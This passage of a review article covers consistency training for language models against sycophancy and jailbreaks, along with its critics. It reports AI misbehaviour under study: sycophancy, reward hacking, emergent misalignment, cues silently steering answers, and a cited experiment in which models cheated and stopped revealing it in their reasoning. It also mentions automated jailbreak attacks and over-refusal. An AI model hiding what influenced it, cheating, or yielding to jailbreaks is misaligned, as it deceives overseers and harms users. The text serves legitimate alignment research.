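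where the first term is the student's log-probability for the token and the second is the teacher's. Suppose a user suggests answer A, and the student gives A a probability of 0.6 while the teacher gives it only 0.1. The difference is ln 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the student less likely to choose A. The student then generates new responses for the next step, so the teacher always corrects its current mistakes.

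Han and colleagues studied sycophancy in three open-weight models with reasoning switched on. They trained the models on 14,222 prompt pairs adapted from Chua and colleagues' data and tested them on 6,000 pairs built from other questions.

| Model | User's wrong answer chosen: before / BCT / OPCT | Biased reasoning rate: before / BCT / OPCT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% / 12.9% / 8.6% | 10.3% / 6.6% / 2.5% |
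| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% / 12.0% / 8.9% | 13.3% / 6.6% / 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% / 8.7% / 6.7% | 5.6% / 3.3% / 1.2% |

On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. OPCT left less than half as much sycophancy as BCT did when measured by the biased reasoning rate, which discounts accidental choices.

For jailbreaks, the team trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 others. Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. The team then trained an attacking model against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts per request. The attacker got harmful answers to at least 94% of requests from the undefended models, and to at most 1.2% after OPCT. The paper is inconsistent about the attacker's average success rate after BCT. The abstract implies 13%, the main text gives 5% and the appendix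 gives about 10%. OPCT does better than BCT on any of these figures, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

The largest differences were in general ability. After jailbreak training with BCT, the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, while OPCT left it at 88.4%. But OPCT cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 80.8% to 59.2%, almost as much as BCT, which cut it to 57.4%.

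The jailbreak comparison also puts BCT at a disadvantage. Han and colleagues ran BCT for five to nine passes over the data at ten times the learning rate of OPCT, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one pass. Given what Joshi and colleagues found about learning rates, some of the damage probably comes from these settings. The sycophancy comparison is fairer in this respect because both methods used a single pass.

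OPCT is much slower than BCT because the student has to generate new responses throughout training. The sycophancy runs took about 48 hours with OPCT and about 2.5 hours with BCT. Han and colleagues didn't compare OPCT with DPO or with training on another model's answers, so their results show an advantage over BCT but don't establish which training targets work best overall.

### Recontextualization

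Han and colleagues also used OPCT to teach models to mention safety hazards. The teacher's prompt included a relevant safety fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes for small children, and the student had to learn to mention it without the reminder. OPCT did better than SFT on two of three models and equally well on the third. BCT instead adds harmful text to the student's prompt, but in both cases the model learns to behave as it would with a better prompt.

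Recontextualization uses the same idea to stop reinforcement learning from rewarding bad behaviour by mistake. For instance, a model might receive high rewards for deceptive answers because the reward system fails to detect the deception. To counter this, the developer asks the model to be honest and collects its responses, then replaces that instruction with a neutral one, or even an instruction to lie, before updating the model. The model therefore learns to give the more honest responses when the prompt permits or invites dishonesty.

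Azarbal and colleagues, including Turner, published the technique in October 2025. They developed it in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, where Turner and Alex Cloud supervised the project. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a reward that favoured sycophancy as well as good answers. The model's answers were similar in quality with recontextualization and with ordinary training, but recontextualization made them less sycophantic. It also made the model about 2% worse at following precise instructions, possibly because the responses no longer matched the prompts in the training data.

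Irpan and colleagues describe BCT as a kind of recontextualization because it generates responses with one prompt, then trains the model to give the same responses to a second prompt that is more likely to cause bad behaviour. BCT is simpler because it uses no reward, and its first prompt leaves out the cue but doesn't ask for good behaviour. If a model tends to lie, a developer using recontextualization can generate the responses with a prompt that asks for honesty, whereas standard BCT would train the model to repeat the lie.

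## Praise, objections and admitted limits

The paper drew little published comment when it appeared, and most of it was short and favourable. The most prominent response came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in issue 434 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI* (November 2025). Clark praised BCT's simplicity and argued that developers tend to adopt methods with few components. He wrote that BCT "works a lot better than two reasonably strong baselines", which were DPO and SFT on stored answers.

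This is fair for sycophancy. On the combined score for resistance and accuracy, BCT beat training on stored answers on all five models and DPO on four. It isn't true for jailbreaks. Averaged over the two attack sets, DPO let fewer attacks through than BCT on three of the five models and about as many on Flash. On Gemma 3 4B, 27% of attacks succeeded after BCT, 22% after DPO and 11% after training on stored answers. BCT's advantage over DPO was in helpfulness. All five models answered more harmless prompts after BCT than after DPO, though on two of them the difference was less than a point.

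Tim Kellogg made a different argument for the method in his Bluesky thread *Consistency Training* (2025). He argued that developers can get ahead of new edge cases simply by training longer, because any prompt and response can serve as a starting point and a language model can rewrite the prompt. But longer training can't make up for poorly chosen ways of rewriting prompts. Irpan and colleagues are more reserved than Kellogg, and acknowledge that people must still choose the clean prompts, design the ways of wrapping them, and build filters that keep only the prompts on which the model behaves well.

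A LessWrong roundup, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, included the paper and noted the increase in over-refusal. Its sycophancy figures are wrong, however. It reports that BCT raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from about 73% to 90%, but Flash started at 86%. (Flash did score 73% after DPO, which may be the source of the error.)

More substantial criticism came in 2026, from researchers who ran the methods themselves.

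### Ignoring too much

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information may learn to ignore relevant information too. They report only a small effect on instruction-following, but add that their tests were not exhaustive and that BCT and ACT may harm attention to detail more than they measured. Those tests were for over-refusal and recorded whether a model answered but not how well, and even on them the effect of BCT on Flash was not small.

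About a month after Clark's newsletter, *Gem's Pragmatic Gap*, a post on the blog Thinking A.I.des, made a similar complaint more forcefully. It compares consistency training to teaching someone to respond identically to polite and rude questions, which leaves them "tone-deaf" to rudeness instead of able to spot it. The blogger credits this comparison to Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model. Clark had compared the method to reading books by criminals to recognise a scam. The blogger's comparison is closer to how BCT works, because nothing in the training requires the model to identify the cue.

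The blogger also misreads the paper on two other points. He or she assumes that Google has already used the method on the public Flash model, but the paper describes experiments and reports no deployment. The blogger also claims that consistency training produces models that good arguments and new evidence can't persuade. The wrapped prompts in the paper contain a user's bare opinion or a jailbreak, so the authors did not train models to resist evidence. It is still fair to ask whether models that learn to ignore opinions would also ignore evidence.

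Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied the closely related question of whether a model that resists wrong suggestions still follows correct ones. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two newer methods. They then took questions that a model answered wrongly on its own and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or another wrong one.

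Before training, the models followed both correct and wrong suggestions more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the two rates fell by about the same amount. Across the four methods, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

The training objective explains this result, because a model can minimise the loss by ignoring every suggestion. In Gupta and colleagues' training data, 239 of the 1,213 suggestions were correct. But on 144 of those questions, Gemma's clean answer disagreed with the suggestion, so BCT trained the model to reject a correct answer. In the data that Irpan and colleagues used, the user was always wrong, so training favoured ignoring suggestions even more.

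The team tried to fix BCT by checking its training targets against an answer key. They kept correct targets, replaced wrong targets if the suggestion was correct, and dropped the remaining examples. The resulting models followed correct suggestions more often than models trained with ordinary BCT, but they also followed wrong ones more often.

How much this matters is debatable. The suggestions contained no evidence, and the model couldn't answer these questions by itself, so it had little basis for telling a correct suggestion from a wrong one. Consistency training is arguably meant to make a model treat the two alike. The harm depends on the user. If a doctor mentions a likely diagnosis, that opinion is evidence, and a model that discounts it will probably give worse answers.

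Gupta and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to the blogger's worry. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that training a model only to resist persuasion makes it worse at accepting useful persuasion. Tang and Khanna trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on targets equivalent to BCT's, and the models became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer. Wang and colleagues offer a possible remedy. They used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on prompts whose cues were correct half the time. Their models still performed well when the cue was correct, but this method needs an answer key, which BCT was designed to do without.

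Gupta and colleagues also found cases where the trained models still followed wrong suggestions. In training, every suggestion came before the question. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong suggestions, and BCT made Llama more suggestible than before training. Varying the position during training made BCT effective on both models when the suggestion came at the end, but halved its benefit on Llama when the suggestion came first. Irpan and colleagues didn't test whether models still resist a trained cue when it appears in a different position.

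The study also included the self-training control missing from the 2025 paper. On Gemma, the control reduced how often the model followed wrong suggestions of the kind used in training, by two thirds as much as BCT did. On Llama, it made the model follow cues more often. Both models are small and gave one-letter answers without reasoning, so the results may not carry over to larger models that reason before answering.

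There is some evidence that this kind of training preserves general abilities. *Gemma Gets Help*, a forum post, describes using BCT to make a Gemma model respond more calmly to frustrating prompts. The model's responses showed much less frustration, and its scores did not drop on MMLU or on MTBench, a test of conversational ability. However, the training targets were calmer rewrites of frustrated responses rather than the model's own answers to clean prompts. Neither benchmark tests whether a model still takes account of useful remarks from a user.

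### Leaving the cue unmentioned

BCT trains a model to respond to a wrapped prompt as it did to the clean one. The clean prompt doesn't contain the cue, so the response doesn't mention it, and BCT therefore also trains the model not to mention the cue. This is harmless if the cue no longer affects the answer, but if it still does, anyone reading the model's reasoning loses a sign of what went wrong. Chua and colleagues had already reported that models often follow cues without mentioning them, so BCT could make an existing problem worse.

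Irpan and colleagues do not list this among their limitations. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, using Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, both of which reasoned before answering. They trained the models on one cue, in which the user gives a short argument for a wrong answer and claims to have read it somewhere. They then tested the models on that cue and five others, using multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark.

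They used two main measures. The switch rate is the share of questions on which adding the cue changes the model's answer to the one the cue favours. The verbalisation rate is the share of those switched responses that contain any text that would make no sense without the cue.

BCT lowered the switch rate on the trained cue in both models. On the five other cues, it lowered the average rate for Llama but not significantly for gpt-oss-20b, mainly because that model became more likely to defend a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. The verbalisation rate fell substantially in both models, both on the trained cue and on average across the others. It stayed close to the original in a control trained only on clean prompts, so the drop came from the consistency training rather than fine-tuning in general.

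Chance could produce a similar pattern. The models got more than three quarters of these questions wrong even without a cue, so they were probably often guessing, and some of the switches must have been accidental. If BCT removes real influence, accidents make up a larger share of the remaining switches, and there is no reason to expect a model to mention a cue that didn't affect it. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their switch rate includes accidental switches. But accidents can't explain the result for gpt-oss-20b on the untrained cues, where mentions fell although the switch rate hardly changed. The evidence that BCT suppresses mentions of influential cues is therefore fairly strong for these two models.

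The practical loss is harder to judge because the measure counts even indirect references to the cue, which a reader who didn't know about the cue might miss. The original models' verbalisation rates may therefore overstate how clearly they revealed the cue.

### Rate matching

Imran and colleagues propose a remedy called rate matching consistency training (RMCT), which uses reinforcement learning and scores only the final answer. For each question, the model writes 128 responses to the wrapped prompt and 128 to the clean one. Each response to the wrapped prompt then receives the reward

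$$R = -(q_{\text{wrapped}} - q_{\text{clean}})(T - q_{\text{wrapped}})$$

where *q*_wrapped and *q*_clean are the shares of responses to each prompt that choose the cued answer. *T* is 1 if this particular response chooses it and 0 if not. Suppose the model chooses the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that chooses it receives −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response receives +0.14. Training therefore makes the cued answer less common until the two rates match. The reward takes no account of the rest of the response, so the model can mention the cue without a penalty.

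RMCT lowered the switch rate on the trained cue, though by less than BCT did. On the five untrained cues, it did as well as BCT on Llama and better on gpt-oss-20b. The verbalisation rate didn't fall significantly on any untrained cue, and the average across those cues rose on gpt-oss-20b. On the trained cue, however, gpt-oss-20b's verbalisation rate fell.

RMCT needs less data than BCT but more computation. It worked with 64 training questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000. But RMCT required 256 responses per question, or 16,384 in total, compared with 4,096 training examples for BCT. By that count, RMCT takes roughly four times as much computation.

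Scoring only the answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. Imran and colleagues cite a November 2025 paper by Drori and colleagues, including Turner, which examines how training a model's output can also change its reasoning. The *AI Safety at the Frontier* roundup describes an experiment from that paper in which models had to cheat to complete a task, and training penalised them for mentioning the cheating in their output. Their reasoning then revealed the cheating less often, falling from about 80% of cases to 10%, while the models still completed the task more than 95% of the time. The risk is probably smaller for RMCT, which doesn't directly penalise such mentions.

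RMCT also doesn't solve the problem of models learning to ignore correct suggestions. It was one of the four methods that Gupta and colleagues tested, and it reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. On Gemma, some of its apparent success came from a new preference for answer D, which the model chose on 54% of questions without a cue and which made it less likely to follow suggestions of other letters.

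### Making bad behaviour consistent

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe, so they filtered out clean prompts on which the model behaved badly. Such a filter is easy to build for jailbreaks, since refusals are easy to recognise, but it can't remove a fault the developer hasn't noticed.

Africa and Mani tested 108 deliberately misaligned versions of open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults: sycophancy, reward hacking, reliance on misleading patterns in data, or emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad misbehaviour. They applied seven consistency methods: BCT, ACT and five in which the model generates new training answers, for example by revising its own draft or choosing the response in which it is most confident.

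BCT and ACT both reduced reward hacking, and each reduced emergent misalignment by about 17 percentage points. Both raised sycophancy on average, though it fell in 7 of 20 runs with BCT and only 2 of 20 with ACT. Across all the methods, sycophancy fell in a quarter of 174 runs.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens stable ones. To test this, they compared the training answers produced by a smaller and a larger Llama model. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where they followed a rigid template of validation and praise.

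The template may explain how BCT could spread sycophancy. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion to agree with. A model can pass on sycophancy from such a prompt only if its answer is sycophantic in some other way, for instance by praising the user.

The warning applies less to finished chat models than to models earlier in training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 20 points in base versions of Llama, which had not been instruction-tuned, but the average change in the instruction-tuned versions was close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash is more like the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means before using consistency training, and to test a model's safety again afterwards.

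They also found that the misaligned models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of such compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. Consistency may not be the cause, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

Africa, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, also co-wrote the rate-matching paper and the study by Gautam and colleagues. Gupta worked on both before leading the study of correct suggestions. Much of the later evidence on BCT and ACT therefore comes from a small group of collaborators, who mostly used open-weight models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.
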